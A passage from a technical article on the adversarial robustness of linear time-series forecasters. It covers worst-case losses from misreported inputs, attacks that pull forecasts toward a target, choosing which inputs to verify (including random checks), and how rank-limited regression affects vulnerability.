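(0, Wed, Thu) → (Wed, Thu, Fri) → (Thu, Fri, Sat) → (Fri, Sat, Sun).

After h steps the list holds only forecasts, so M = SʰZ. For the three days, M has rows (−1, 1.5), (−1.5, 1.25) and (−1.25, 0.375), the same weights that substitution gives. If the rule has more lags than there are days to forecast, Alfeld and colleagues lengthen the horizon to d days and give the extra forecasts no weight in the loss.

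The second column of M, the response to an error of 1 in Thursday's price, also determines the first column. An error of 1 in Wednesday's price lowers Friday's forecast by 1, and its effect on later forecasts is the same as that of an error of −1 in the latest value.

### Longer horizons

Suppose the loss is the sum of the squared changes in all h forecasts and the attacker has an energy budget c. Each extra day adds a row to M and adds a squared change, which cannot be negative, to the loss of every attack, so the worst-case loss cannot fall as the horizon grows.

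With a single lag, M is the column (θ, θ², …, θʰ), and the attacker can only misreport the latest value. The worst-case loss is a geometric series:

c²(θ² + θ⁴ + … + θ^{2h}) = c²θ²(1 − θ^{2h})/(1 − θ²).

For c = 1 and θ = 0.9, the loss is 3.29 over seven days and never exceeds 0.81/0.19 ≈ 4.26. For θ = 1, every forecast moves by the full misreport, so the loss over h days is h. For θ = 1.1, the loss is 16.1 over seven days and grows by a factor approaching 1.21 with each further day.

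With more lags, the long-run behaviour depends on the roots of the polynomial

z^d − θ₁z^{d−1} − … − θ_d.

If all the roots are smaller than 1 in absolute value, the rule is stationary, meaning that a series generated by the rule plus random shocks can keep a constant mean and variance. The effect of any single misreport then eventually dies out. The roots of the running example are 0.75 ± 0.66i, which have absolute value exactly 1, so a misreport makes the forecasts oscillate forever with a period of about 8.7 days. The example's worst-case loss is 8.25 for three days, 16.8 for seven and 60.4 for thirty. In the long run, it grows by about 2 per day on average.

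To find the limit for a stationary rule, let A be the one-step matrix for a list of exactly d values, and let e = (0, …, 0, 1) pick out the latest one. The forecast k days ahead is eᵀAᵏx, so row k of M is eᵀAᵏ. Write Q_h for MᵀM with a horizon of h days. Then

Q_h = (Aᵀ)eeᵀA + (Aᵀ)²eeᵀA² + … + (Aᵀ)ʰeeᵀAʰ.

The eigenvalues of A are the roots of the polynomial. If ρ is any number between the largest of their absolute values and 1, there is a constant K with ‖Aᵏ‖₂ ≤ Kρᵏ for every k. The terms of the sum therefore shrink at least as fast as K²ρ^{2k}, and Q_h converges to a limit Q. Extending the horizon by a day gives Q_{h+1} = Aᵀ(Q_h + eeᵀ)A, so the limit satisfies

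Q = Aᵀ(Q + eeᵀ)A.

This is a discrete Lyapunov equation. It is linear in the entries of Q, so a rule with two lags gives three equations in three unknowns. The solution is unique because the difference D between any two solutions would satisfy D = (Aᵀ)ᵏDAᵏ for every k, and the right side shrinks to zero as k grows. The worst-case loss over an unlimited horizon is c² times the largest eigenvalue of Q, and the corresponding eigenvector gives the attack. With one lag, the equation becomes Q = θ²(Q + 1), which again gives θ²/(1 − θ²).

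Weighting all future days equally makes sense only if the forecaster will use all the forecasts. *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control* (Li, Topcu and Chinchali, 2022) studies a controller that plans using an external time series, as a battery operator uses electricity demand. For a linear controller with quadratic costs and no binding constraints, an error v in the series raises the operating cost by vᵀΨv, where Ψ depends only on the controller. If the series comes from an otherwise accurate linear forecaster, v = Mα and Ψ gives the loss weights W.

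### Stationary rules that amplify

A rule can be stationary and still turn a small misreport into a large error. Take lags (1.8, −0.81), for which both roots are 0.9. An error of 1 in the latest value changes the forecast k days ahead by (k + 1) · 0.9ᵏ. This is 1.8 on the first day, rises to 3.87 on the eighth and ninth, and only then begins to decline. Over an unlimited horizon the squared changes add up to

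(1 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.81)³ − 1 ≈ 263,

compared with 4.26 for the one-lag rule whose root is also 0.9. An attacker who can also misreport the value before does still better. The largest eigenvalue of Q is about 435, and the worst attack is about (0.63, −0.78), which again falsifies the trend.

| Weights, latest value first | Size of largest root | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
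| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 3.29 | 4.26 | 4.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 30 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 16.1 | 1,749 | infinite |
| 1.5, −1 | 1 | 3.25 | 16.8 | 60.4 | infinite |
| 1.8, −0.81 | 0.9 | 3.90 | 105.8 | 417 | 435 |

*Worst-case loss with c = 1, calculated from the formulas above.*

Over a week, the stationary rule in the last row is six times as vulnerable as the running example, which is not stationary. The running example becomes the more vulnerable of the two only when the horizon exceeds 200 days. The roots determine how fast errors eventually shrink, but they do not determine the constant K, which can be large enough that errors grow before they shrink. This temporary growth is called transient growth, and it is what the fluid-flow studies mentioned earlier were designed to measure. It gets rapidly worse as a repeated root approaches 1. With roots at 0.99, a unit error in the latest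 value adds about 49 to the summed squares for a one-lag rule and about 250,000 for a rule with two equal roots.

We would overestimate the practical danger from these figures if we ignored the scale of the series, because the same feedback also amplifies ordinary random shocks. If each day brings a shock with standard deviation 1, a series that follows the last rule has a standard deviation of about 16, and its eight-day forecast has a typical error of 8.4 without any attack. Misreporting the latest value by 1, a small amount for such a series, moves that forecast by 3.87, which is noticeable but less than the typical error.

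Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, analyse a neural forecaster with its nonlinear parts replaced by the identity. This makes the forecaster a linear map from a window of past values to h forecasts, so its spectral norm gives the worst case. The map has an encoder, which processes the window, and a decoder, which feeds its predictions back into itself. They argue that the worst case can grow exponentially with the length of the window if the encoder is unstable, and with the horizon h if the feedback loop is unstable.

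Their experiment only partly supports this. They trained linear predictors on a noisy sine wave, and attacks did more damage as either the window or the horizon got longer. But when they varied the horizon, the largest eigenvalue of the feedback loop stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 in size, and a worst-case loss normally rises with the horizon even for a stable rule. When they varied the window, the encoder's largest eigenvalue was between 0.87 and 0.93, so an unstable encoder cannot explain the increase.

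### Attacking the whole series

So far the attacker has falsified one window of d values. Many forecasters instead predict only the next day, wait for the new figure, and predict again. Suppose that an attacker can alter every figure in the series, by a_t on day t. The next day's forecast then changes by

u_{t+1} = θ₁a_t + θ₂a_{t−1} + … + θ_d a_{t−d+1}.

Engineers call such an operation a filter. If the misreports form a wave with frequency ω, the changes in the forecasts form a wave with the same frequency, and the filter multiplies its amplitude by

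|H(ω)| = |θ₁e^{−iω} + θ₂e^{−2iω} + … + θ_d e^{−idω}|.

This function of ω is the size of the filter's frequency response, H(ω). Every sequence of misreports with finite energy is a combination of waves, and by Parseval's theorem its energy is the combined energy of those waves. The filter multiplies the energy of the wave at frequency ω by |H(ω)|², so it multiplies the total energy by at most the largest value of |H(ω)|². A wave at the frequency where |H(ω)| is largest comes as close to this bound as we like if it lasts long enough.

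For the running example, |H(ω)|² = 3.25 − 3cos ω. A constant misreport has ω = 0 and a gain |H(ω)| of 0.5. A misreport that alternates in sign from day to day has ω = π and a gain of 2.5, compared with 1.80 for an attack on a single window. With n days to falsify, the exact worst-case loss is c²(3.25 + 3cos(π/(n + 1))), which is 3.25c² for one day, 4.75c² for two and 6.13c² for ten, and approaches 6.25c² as n grows.

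The gain is higher because each false figure affects more than one forecast. Wednesday's misreport enters the forecasts for Thursday and Friday but counts only once toward the size of the attack. Since each figure appears in d windows, the peak gain lies between ‖θ‖₂ and √d‖θ‖₂. It is also at most ‖θ‖₁, a bound the running example attains.

Reusing each day's figure in several windows also restricts the attacker. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that methods which attack each window separately may change the same day's figure by different amounts in different windows, and it requires a single change per time stamp. In the running example, this requirement weakens the attack only slightly. If every window may contain misreports of total energy c², separate attacks move each forecast by 1.80c, while a consistent attack of ±c/√2, alternating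 in sign, moves each by 1.77c. The requirement weakens the attack more for a rule with weights (1, 1, −1). Separate attacks move each forecast by 1.73c, while the best consistent wave with the same average energy per window moves them by a root-mean-square 1.29c.

In control theory, the H-infinity norm of a stable linear system is the largest factor by which the system can multiply the length of an input signal. For one input and one output, the norm is the peak magnitude of the frequency response. For several outputs, it is the largest singular value of the frequency-response matrix over all frequencies. If the forecaster in the running example also issues a two-day forecast every day, the worst frequency is still ω = π, and for c = 1 the worst-case loss is 2.5² + 2.75² ≈ 13.81, about twice the 6.92 for a single window.

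A filter that uses only d reported values has a finite H-infinity norm whatever its roots are, because real figures replace the forecasts each day and stop the feedback. The rule with lag coefficients (1.8, −0.81) has a peak gain of only 2.61. Its large losses over long horizons come entirely from feeding forecasts back into the rule.

An energy budget doesn't account for how easy a misreport is to notice, and an alternating one might be easy to notice. Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, objects to using norm budgets to model how attackers avoid detection, since even small changes in one direction can look like a structural break. In his simulation, a supermarket orders stock from a sales forecast and monitors how well the model predicts each new figure. An attacker falsifies three weeks of sales to cut the order from 136 units to 116. The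 attack with the smallest 2-norm triggers the monitor, but an attack designed to evade the monitor achieves the same cut without triggering it, by gradually lowering reported weekend sales. The H-infinity bound still holds for such an attacker if the energy budget is right, but the worst sequence may be one that the monitor would catch.

### Pulling forecasts towards a target

In the attractive attacks of Alfeld and colleagues' 2016 paper, the attacker minimizes the weighted squared distance between the h forecasts and a target t. If g = t − Mx is the gap between the target and the clean forecasts, this distance is

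(Mα − g)ᵀW(Mα − g) = αᵀMᵀWMα − 2gᵀWMα + gᵀWg.

This function is convex, and the hacker's limits (0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ c) and the trader's (αᵢ ≥ 0, with a total of at most c) are linear inequalities, so the attack is the solution of a quadratic programme. The paper mill has no hard limit but pays λαᵀHα for its changes, where H describes the costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α = (MᵀWM + λH)⁻¹MᵀWg.

(The paper has 2λ in place of λ because it halves the loss but not the cost.)

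Even an attacker without limits may be unable to hit the target. Three forecasts from a two-lag rule depend on only two numbers, and in the running example they always satisfy Sunday = 1.5 · Saturday − Friday. The target (5, 5, 5) does not satisfy this equation. The nearest reachable forecasts are about (4.41, 5.88, 4.41), at a squared distance of 1.47. Alfeld and colleagues call the remaining distance the attacker's disappointment. Reaching these forecasts requires reporting −3.31 for Wednesday and 0.74 for Thursday, so an attacker who must report positive prices cannot get this close to the target.

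The researchers compared the optimal attack with two simpler ones. A random attacker tried 100 random attacks and kept the best. A greedy attacker chose the best misreport for the latest value, then for the value before it, and so on, without revising earlier choices. The forecasters were stationary rules with five lags and a seven-day horizon, and each misreport had size at most 1/3. On four rules with 1,000 targets each, the optimal attack's advantage varied too much to show a clear benefit. The researchers then drew 1,000 different rules with one target each. The greedy attack did slightly better than the random one in both mean and median, and the optimal attack did much better than either.

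For a more realistic case, they fitted a five-lag rule to US natural gas prices from 2014 and forecast ten days. One attacker wanted price spikes of 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips of the same size on those days. Both could only raise past figures, by at most 0.1 in total. The first attacker produced both spikes, while the second produced the later dip but largely failed to produce the earlier one. The best reachable forecast included the earlier dip, so the limits on the attacker prevented it, not the rule.

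Greedy attacks came closer to optimal as the two-sided limit on each misreport shrank. The formula predicts this, because for small α the quadratic term is negligible and the best change to each input no longer depends on the others. The simple attacks are therefore a poor guide to the worst case mainly when the attacker can make large misreports.

### Pushing the environment

Chen and Zhu consider an attacker who adds a push u_t each day to the process that generates the series. The forecaster sees the true values of the altered series. The attacker must choose each push without knowing future shocks, and minimizes the squared distance between the forecasts and the attacker's targets for them, plus λu_t² for each push.

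If the price in the running example really follows the forecasting rule, a single push to the actual price carries forward into later prices. Pushing Thursday's price up by 1 changes the following prices by 1.5, 1.25, 0.375 and so on. Misreporting Thursday's price by 1 changes only the next-day forecasts for Friday and Saturday, because later forecasts use only correct prices. With lag coefficients (1.8, −0.81), a steady push of 0.1 per day eventually raises the series by 10 and the next-day forecast by 9.9. The forecast then misses the actual price only by the latest push of 0.1, so its distance from the clean forecast no longer measures its error.

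For linear processes, the attacker's problem is a linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem. The solution works backwards from the last day, computing the future cost of each possible state and then the best push as a linear function of the current state. Looking ahead can be essential. In one simulation, the process had lags (0.4, −0.3, −0.7) and the attacker wanted forecasts that oscillated half as widely. The average cost over 50 trials was 133.9 without an attack, 11.5 for the optimal attacker and 1,492 for an attacker who minimized only the immediate cost. The largest roots of this process have an absolute value of about 1.016, so the effects of short-sighted pushes do not fade. In a second simulation, based on a nonlinear model of US output growth, the short-sighted attacker's cost was only about 7% above the forward-looking attacker's.

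In another simulation, an attacker who first had to estimate both the process and the forecasting rule from observations still reached the target, at about three times the cost of a fully informed attacker.

### One matrix for all horizons

Many recent linear forecasters compute all h forecasts at once, multiplying a long window of L past values by an h × L matrix, instead of feeding each forecast back in to produce the next. This matrix is M, and training can set each of its entries independently. Its largest singular value still measures the effect of the worst attack. Instability can no longer compound from day to day, although a model fitted to an explosive series may learn large weights for distant forecast days.

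Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, show that several of these designs are the same model. DLinear, for example, splits the window into a moving average and a remainder, then applies weights C to the average and B to the remainder. If D is the matrix that takes the moving average, the model multiplies the window by B − BD + CD. A forecaster has to take the norm of this combined matrix, since the norms of B and C alone can be misleading.

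Another design, NLinear, subtracts the latest value from the window and adds it back to every forecast. Toner and Darlow prove that each row of its combined matrix must then sum to 1, so raising every input by the same amount raises every forecast by that amount. For any choice of weights, the worst-case loss is therefore at least c²h/L with an energy budget and at least c²h with a separate limit on each input. For a window of 90 values and a horizon of 30, these lower bounds are c²/3 and 30c².

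A third design, RLinear, rescales each window by its standard deviation σ(x), which makes the forecast Mx + bσ(x). The change an attack causes in the forecast therefore depends on the input x unless b is zero. But an attack of length c can change σ(x) by at most c/√L, so the forecast changes by at most c(‖M‖₂ + ‖b‖₂/√L).

A longer window also leaves more freedom in choosing the weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristic Root Analysis and Regularization for Linear Time Series Forecasting*, observe that a window longer than the underlying rule requires allows many equivalent representations of the same dynamics. These can have very different norms. If prices follow the running example exactly, then

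Friday = 0.794 · Thursday + 0.059 · Wednesday − 0.706 · Tuesday

gives the same forecast as the original rule. The length of its weight vector is 1.06 instead of 1.80, so the worst-case loss falls from 3.25c² to 1.13c². The saving has a price if the series also has random shocks. The new rule makes part of Thursday's shock an error in Friday's forecast, which raises the mean squared error by about 50%.

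Fitting many weights to noisy data has the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues show that when a series is pure noise, the fitted weights approach their correct value of zero only at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the length of the series. With T = 10,000 and 90 lags, a typical weight is about 0.01 in size. An attacker with an energy budget of 1 can then move a one-day forecast by about 0.09, but one who can shift every input by 1 can move it by about 0.72, even though the inputs contain no information about the next value.

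Linear forecasters appear fragile when compared with other kinds of model. Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness*, trained nine types of forecaster on six industrial data sets, then disturbed the inputs with realistic faults such as sensor drift, outliers and missing data. DLinear, a linear model, had the lowest average test error, 0.26, but also the lowest robustness score, 0.28. A recurrent neural network had the highest robustness score, 0.64, with a test error of 0.50. The robustness scores varied widely between data sets, with standard deviations of 0.25 for DLinear and 0.34 for the recurrent network.

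The faults in this test are not worst-case attacks, and the score depends partly on accuracy. The ratio of clean error to disturbed error is averaged for each fault, and the score is the product of these averages. If a fault added 0.1 to the squared error of both models, the ratio would be 0.72 for DLinear and 0.83 for the recurrent network. DLinear would look less robust only because its clean error was smaller.

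## Choosing which input to verify

A forecaster who has to keep a vulnerable rule can still check some of its inputs. An insurer, for example, can confirm an applicant's age with a third party. *Identifying Adversary Characteristics from an Observed Attack* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) distinguishes defences that alter the model from those that act within the broader system, such as anomaly detection. Checking an input limits what the attacker can do without changing the model.

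In the 2017 paper by Alfeld and colleagues, the forecaster checks one input, and the attacker learns which one and then chooses the misreports. They argue that this order is realistic because an attacker may find out about the check through outside channels. They also assume the check is perfect, so the attacker cannot misreport the checked input.

### A check deletes a column

A misreport on input i affects the prediction only through column i of M. Checking that input forces αᵢ = 0, so we can delete the column. With a plain energy budget, the worst-case loss is then c² times the squared spectral norm of the remaining columns.

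In the two-day forecast, deleting one column leaves only one other, and the spectral norm of a single column is its length. For c = 1:

| Check | Column left to the attacker | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | both | 6.92 |
| Wednesday | Thursday's, (1.5, 1.25) | 3.81 |
| Thursday | Wednesday's, (−1, −1.5) | 3.25 |

The forecaster should therefore check Thursday.

To model a check on input i, Alfeld and colleagues set row i and column i of G⁻¹ to zero and compute the norm of VMG⁻¹ as before. The zeros represent an input that is infinitely hard to falsify. Representing this in the budget matrix C would require infinite entries, and its factor G would not exist, but the formula for the worst attack uses only G⁻¹. The forecaster repeats the calculation for each possible check and picks the one with the smallest norm. Partial checks can be compared in the same way, since a partial check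 shrinks a column instead of setting it to zero. Making Thursday's price twice as hard to falsify, as in the earlier example, leaves a loss of 4.14.

Zeroing entries of G⁻¹ gives the right answer if C is diagonal, but it can fail otherwise. For example, the auditor's budget from before was α_W² + α_T² + (α_T − α_W)² ≤ 1. If the forecaster checks Wednesday, then α_W = 0 and the budget becomes 2α_T² ≤ 1, which gives a loss of 1.91. Zeroing the entries of G⁻¹ instead gives 2.37 if G is the symmetric square root of C, and other valid choices of G give other values. The safe procedure is to delete row i and column i from C, then factorize and invert what is left.

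The worst attack before any check also shows roughly how much each check would reduce the loss. Let aᵢ be the share of the squared budget that this attack uses on input i. If the forecaster checks that input, the attacker can drop the misreport αᵢ and scale up the others to use the whole budget. The new attack has a component of c√(1 − aᵢ) along the old worst direction, so it causes a loss of at least (1 − aᵢ)c²σ₁². Checking input i therefore cuts the loss by at most the fraction aᵢ. In the two-day forecast, the shares are 46% for Wednesday and 54% for Thursday, and the checks cut the loss by 45% and 53%. For a rule with a hundred equal weights and one output, every share is 1%, so one check cuts the loss by at most 1%.

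Checking one input lowers the worst-case loss, but it can increase the loss from a particular misreport. Suppose a faulty data feed produces the least harmful error of length 1, (0.736, 0.677), which causes a loss of 0.145. If the forecaster corrects Thursday's price alone, the loss rises to 1.76.

### Ten futures markets

Alfeld and colleagues tested the method on daily settlement prices from ten futures markets, including gold, natural gas, rough rice, the Russian rouble and the Nasdaq 100. For each market, they fitted a rule with five lags to about one month of prices and used it to forecast seven days. They used Yule-Walker estimation, which chooses the coefficients so that the correlations the rule implies between nearby days match those in the data. The attacker had a plain energy budget, and the loss was the sum of the squared changes in the forecasts.

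In every market, the best day to check was the last one before the forecast. Checking it cut the worst-case loss by amounts ranging from 78% for the rouble to more than 97% for silver.

The bound above implies that the worst attack put at least 78% of its squared budget on the last day in every market, so checking any other day would have cut the loss by at most 22%. Checking a day at random would have cut it by at most 20% on average, because the five days' shares add up to 100%. The gains in these markets therefore came from choosing the right day to check. Prices may be an especially favourable case, because a rule that predicts no change from the latest price has only one nonzero column, and checking that price removes the whole loss.

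Three limitations narrow what the experiment shows. First, a month has only about 20 trading days, which is little data for estimating five coefficients, and with one fit per market we cannot tell how much the results would vary from month to month. Second, the budget assumes that all five days are equally easy to falsify. If an attacker can alter old records more easily than the latest settlement price, checking the last day is less useful. Third, the loss measures how far an attack moves the model's forecast, and the percentages are the same for every c, so they would be just as large for an attack whose effect is tiny compared with the forecast's ordinary error.

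### Two rules of thumb

In all ten markets, the last day also had the largest coefficient in absolute value. This suggests two shortcuts. The forecaster could always check the day with the largest coefficient, since it has the most influence on the first forecast, which then influences all the others. Or the forecaster could always check the last day, since it enters the first five forecasts directly, while the oldest day enters only the first. Both shortcuts pick the same day in every market, so the market data cannot distinguish between them.

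Alfeld and colleagues drew coefficients for five-lag rules from a standard normal distribution and kept the first 10,000 rules that were stationary. Checking the day with the largest coefficient was optimal for about 55% of the rules, and checking the last day was optimal for about 49%. Neither was optimal for about 24%.

The shortcuts work well when they agree. They picked the same day in about 31% of the rules, and that day was optimal in roughly 94% of those cases. When they disagreed, the largest coefficient was the right choice in about 38% of cases and the last day in about 29%. These figures measure how often a shortcut picks the best day, not how much a wrong choice raises the loss. In the running example, checking the wrong day raises it by only 17%. A forecaster needs neither shortcut, though, because comparing all five checks takes five small singular value decompositions.

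### The two-lag case

To see why simple rules for choosing an input fail, Alfeld and colleagues mapped which input is better to verify for predictors with two lags and two forecasts, with both coefficients between −3 and 3. Neither region of the map was convex, and their curved boundaries formed a shape they call a bat-wing. They left the pattern for future work, but a short calculation explains it.

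Let θ₁ be the weight on Thursday and θ₂ the weight on Wednesday. The squared lengths of the two columns are

Wednesday: θ₂²(1 + θ₁²), Thursday: θ₁² + (θ₁² + θ₂)².

Checking Thursday is better when Wednesday's column is the shorter one. If θ₁ is not zero, this simplifies to

(1 − θ₂)² < θ₁² + 2.

The boundary is a hyperbola. Checking Thursday is better between its two branches, and checking Wednesday is better in the two regions beyond them. Neither of these sets is convex. For example, the coefficients (1.5, −0.95) and (−1.5, −0.95) both favour checking Thursday, but (0.5, −0.95), which lies between them, favours checking Wednesday. The running example is close to the boundary, with 4 on the left and 4.25 on the right.

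The sign of θ₂ matters because Thursday's price affects Saturday's forecast both directly, with weight θ₂, and through Friday's forecast, with weight θ₁². If θ₂ is negative, these effects partly cancel. With coefficients (1, −0.95), an error of 1 in Thursday's price moves the two forecasts by 1 and 0.05, while the same error in Wednesday's price moves both by −0.95. Checking Wednesday's price leaves a loss of 1.00 and checking Thursday's leaves 1.81, so Thursday, which both shortcuts would select, is the wrong choice here.

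The map is symmetric about θ₁ = 0 because reversing the sign of every second value in a series turns θ₁ into −θ₁ but leaves the size of every entry of M unchanged.

About 27% of the area that stationary two-lag rules occupy favours checking Wednesday when the horizon is two days. With no limit on the horizon, this region disappears. Let S be the sum of the squared changes that an error of 1 in Thursday's price causes in all later forecasts. An error of 1 in Wednesday's price acts like an error of θ₂ in Friday's, as noted earlier, so its squared changes, including Friday's, add up to θ₂²(1 + S). Checking Thursday is better if this is less than S, or equivalently if (1 − θ₂²)(1 + S) > 1. The standard formula for the variance of a two-lag series gives

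(1 − θ₂²)(1 + S) = (1 − θ₂)² / ((1 − θ₂)² − θ₁²),

which is greater than 1 unless θ₁ = 0, when the two checks are equally good. The shortcut of checking the last day is therefore always right for stationary two-lag rules over a long enough horizon.

### Checks the attacker cannot foresee

Alfeld and colleagues consider only fixed checks, which the attacker sees in advance. A forecaster who randomly chooses which input to verify, after the attacker has committed to the misreports, can do much better.

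Suppose that the forecaster in the two-day example checks Thursday with probability p and Wednesday otherwise. One of the two misreports always survives, and the expected loss is

3.25pα_W² + 3.8125(1 − p)α_T².

With an energy budget of 1, the attacker can make the expected loss as large as the larger of 3.25p and 3.8125(1 − p). The forecaster does best by making the two equal, which gives p ≈ 0.54 and a worst-case expected loss of about 1.75. This is a little more than half the worst-case loss of 3.25 when the attacker knows the forecaster will check Thursday. At this p, every attack that uses the whole budget has the same expected loss, whatever its direction.

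The gain is large because the worst attack on this rule falsifies both prices in opposite directions, and checking either price prevents that. With many inputs, a single check leaves most pairs open to attack. For a rule with one output and d weights of 1, the worst-case loss is d without a check and d − 1 if the same input is always checked. Choosing the input uniformly at random lowers it to (d − 1)²/d. These values are 2, 1 and 0.5 for two inputs, and 100, 99 and 98.01 for a hundred.

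In general, let Mᵢ be M with column i set to zero, and let pᵢ be the probability of checking input i. The expected loss from an attack α is

αᵀ(p₁M₁ᵀWM₁ + … + p_d M_dᵀWM_d)α.

With a plain energy budget, the maximum expected loss is c² times the largest eigenvalue of the weighted sum in brackets. The forecaster has to choose the probabilities that minimize this eigenvalue. For each fixed α, the expected loss is linear in the probabilities, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Vandenberghe and Boyd (1996), in *Semidefinite Programming*, show how to write this problem as a semidefinite program. We minimize a number t, on the condition that tI minus the weighted sum has no negative eigenvalue. They found that interior-point methods typically solve such programs in 5 to 50 iterations.

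Security agencies have used the same idea. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes software that randomized police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and a similar system that assigned air marshals to flights. Both systems were designed on the assumption that attackers can learn the probabilities by watching long enough, but not where the police or marshals will be on a given day.

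In the two-day forecast, an attacker gains nothing from learning the probabilities, because the attack (0.735, −0.678) causes an expected loss of about 1.75 whatever p is. Keeping p secret therefore cannot lower the worst case. Korzhyk and colleagues note that secrecy also gives no advantage in any finite two-player zero-sum game. Their own security games are not zero-sum, and they show that the best public plan can stop being the best secret plan once an attacker can hit several targets at a time. A forecaster's attacker can also falsify several inputs at once, but a forecaster who plans for the worst case is in effect playing a zero-sum game, so the best public plan is still the best secret plan.

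The benefit of random checks depends on hiding the outcome of the draw. An attacker who learns it before choosing α can use the whole budget on the unchecked price. The expected loss at p = 0.54 then rises to 3.51, which is worse than always checking Thursday.

Random checks lower the average loss but don't limit the loss on any one occasion. If the attacker concentrates the whole attack on Thursday and the forecaster checks Wednesday, the loss is 3.81. A forecaster who could not survive that loss should always check Thursday, which limits the loss to 3.25.

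### Several checks

A forecaster who can check k of d inputs has to choose which d − k columns to leave to the attacker. There are ten combinations to compare with five inputs and two checks, and about 75 billion with 60 inputs and ten checks.

The best pair of inputs to check may not include the best single input, so choosing checks one at a time can miss the best pair. Suppose that input A moves each of two outputs by 0.71, input B moves only the first by 1.1, and input C moves only the second by 1.1. With one check, the forecaster should choose A. This leaves a loss of 1.21, because B and C do not reinforce each other, whereas checking B or C would leave 1.89. With two checks, the forecaster should choose B and C, which leaves a loss of 1. Any pair that includes A leaves 1.21. Checking the longest column first also fails when only one check is available, because A has the shortest column.

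Ipsen and Saibaba (2025), in *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard*, prove that no efficient method can avoid such mistakes in general, unless P = NP. They study how to choose a given number of columns, here the unchecked inputs, with the smallest spectral norm, when that number is at most a third of the number of rows. In their construction, each input moves three outputs by 1/√3 each. The worst-case loss is c² if no two unchecked inputs move the same output, and at least 4c²/3 otherwise. Finding the best checks would therefore determine whether some of the inputs can be chosen so that each output is moved by exactly one of them, which is an NP-complete problem. Even guaranteeing a loss below 4/3 of the minimum is NP-hard.

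The result covers forecasters who check all but a few of their inputs and have at least three times as many outputs as unchecked inputs. Two related problems are easy. If the errors are random, the forecaster needs to minimize the Frobenius norm of the unchecked columns. Ipsen and Saibaba point out that this can be done column by column, so the forecaster should check the k longest columns. The same choice is optimal against an attacker whose total misreport is limited, because the attacker will put all of it on the longest unchecked column.

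Deleting k columns of M cannot bring its largest singular value below σ_{k+1}, the (k+1)th largest singular value of the full matrix, so any k checks leave a loss of at least c²σ_{k+1}². A forecaster can compute this bound before searching for the best inputs to check, and rule out k checks if the bound is already too high.

Engineers who protect control systems face a similar choice. *Katz Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Positive Networks* (2026) covers how to choose a limited number of nodes to monitor to minimize the worst-case disruption, both for a known set of attacked nodes and for all admissible sets. *Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks* (2025) also accounts for the cost of each sensor. In the 2026 paper, an attacker can keep disrupting a monitored system by staying below the alarm threshold, whereas a forecaster's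 check removes the misreport completely.

### Choosing among models

A forecaster can compare several candidate models in the same way, by computing one norm for each model's matrix M. Alfeld and colleagues suggest treating the choice of model as another defensive action. Choi and Alfeld compare regression models with and without a limit on their rank.

A forecaster who can check an input should choose the model and the check together, because the check can change which model is safer. Under an energy budget with c = 1, a model with weights (1, 1) has a worst-case loss of 2, and one with weights (1.5, 0) has a worst-case loss of 2.25. The best check reduces these losses to 1 and 0, respectively.

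Norms don't measure accuracy, so the comparison should also include the residual. The three-day rule for Friday's price from the previous section has a smaller norm than the original rule but a larger ordinary error. If the daily shocks are normal with standard deviation 1, the earlier formula for the mean of the worst squared error gives a lower value for the original rule when the budget c is small, and for the three-day rule once c is above about 0.33.

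If two models are similarly accurate, averaging their forecasts is at least as good as choosing between them at random, the way the forecaster can choose which input to check. By convexity, the squared change in the average forecast is never more than the average of the two squared changes, whatever the attack. For models with weights (1, 1) and (1.5, 0), combining 60% of the first forecast with 40% of the second gives a rule with weights (1.2, 0.6). Its worst-case loss is 1.8, lower than that of either model.

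## What a rank limit does to the worst case

A forecaster with several outputs can fit a separate set of weights for each one or tie the outputs together. Tying them often improves accuracy when the outputs have common causes, but it may change how far an attacker can move the outputs. Choi (2025), in *Does Knowing More Make You Easier to Trick?*, hypothesized that models with tied outputs are more accurate but less robust. A common way to tie outputs is to limit the rank of M. Whether this helps the attacker depends mainly on whether the forecaster fits the model with the same loss that is later used to measure the damage.

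### Reduced-rank regression

The rank of a matrix is the number of its positive singular values. If M has rank r, we can write it as AB, where B condenses the d inputs into r summary numbers and A turns those numbers into h forecasts. Choi and Alfeld give an example of three companies, two of them in food service. Weather and social trends affect both food-service companies, so one summary number might be enough to forecast both profits.

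Least squares without a rank limit makes no use of such connections. Izenman (1979) points out in *Assessing Dimensionality in Multivariate Regression* that it gives the same weights whether the outputs are fitted jointly or separately. Reduced-rank regression instead minimizes the weighted squared error over all matrices of rank at most r. This leaves r(h + d − r) free parameters instead of hd, so the model is less likely to fit noise.

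In *Reduced rank regression for neural communication*, Wu and Pillow (2025) use the method to predict the activity of 37 neurons in one visual area of a primate's brain from that of 111 neurons in another. An unrestricted model has 4,107 weights, while a model of rank 4 has 576 free parameters. Among ranks 1 to 10, rank 4 gave the most accurate predictions on new data. *Reduced Rank Regression Models in Economics and Finance*, by Cubadda and Hecq, surveys how economists apply the method to time series that move together.

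### Four theorems about the ratio of norms

Choi and Alfeld ask how much a rank limit changes the damage that an attacker can do. If M is the unrestricted model and M_r the model of rank r, they bound the ratio

‖VMG⁻¹‖₂ / ‖VM_rG⁻¹‖₂.

A ratio above 1 means the rank limit made the model safer, and a ratio of 2 means it removed three quarters of the worst-case loss.

The bounds use the condition number κ(A) of a matrix A, which is A's largest singular value divided by its smallest. It is 1 if A stretches all directions equally, and large if A stretches some directions much more than others.

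| Case | Loss weights W | Budget matrix C | Claimed lower bound | Claimed upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | identity | identity | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | diagonal | identity | v_r / v_max | v_max / v_r |
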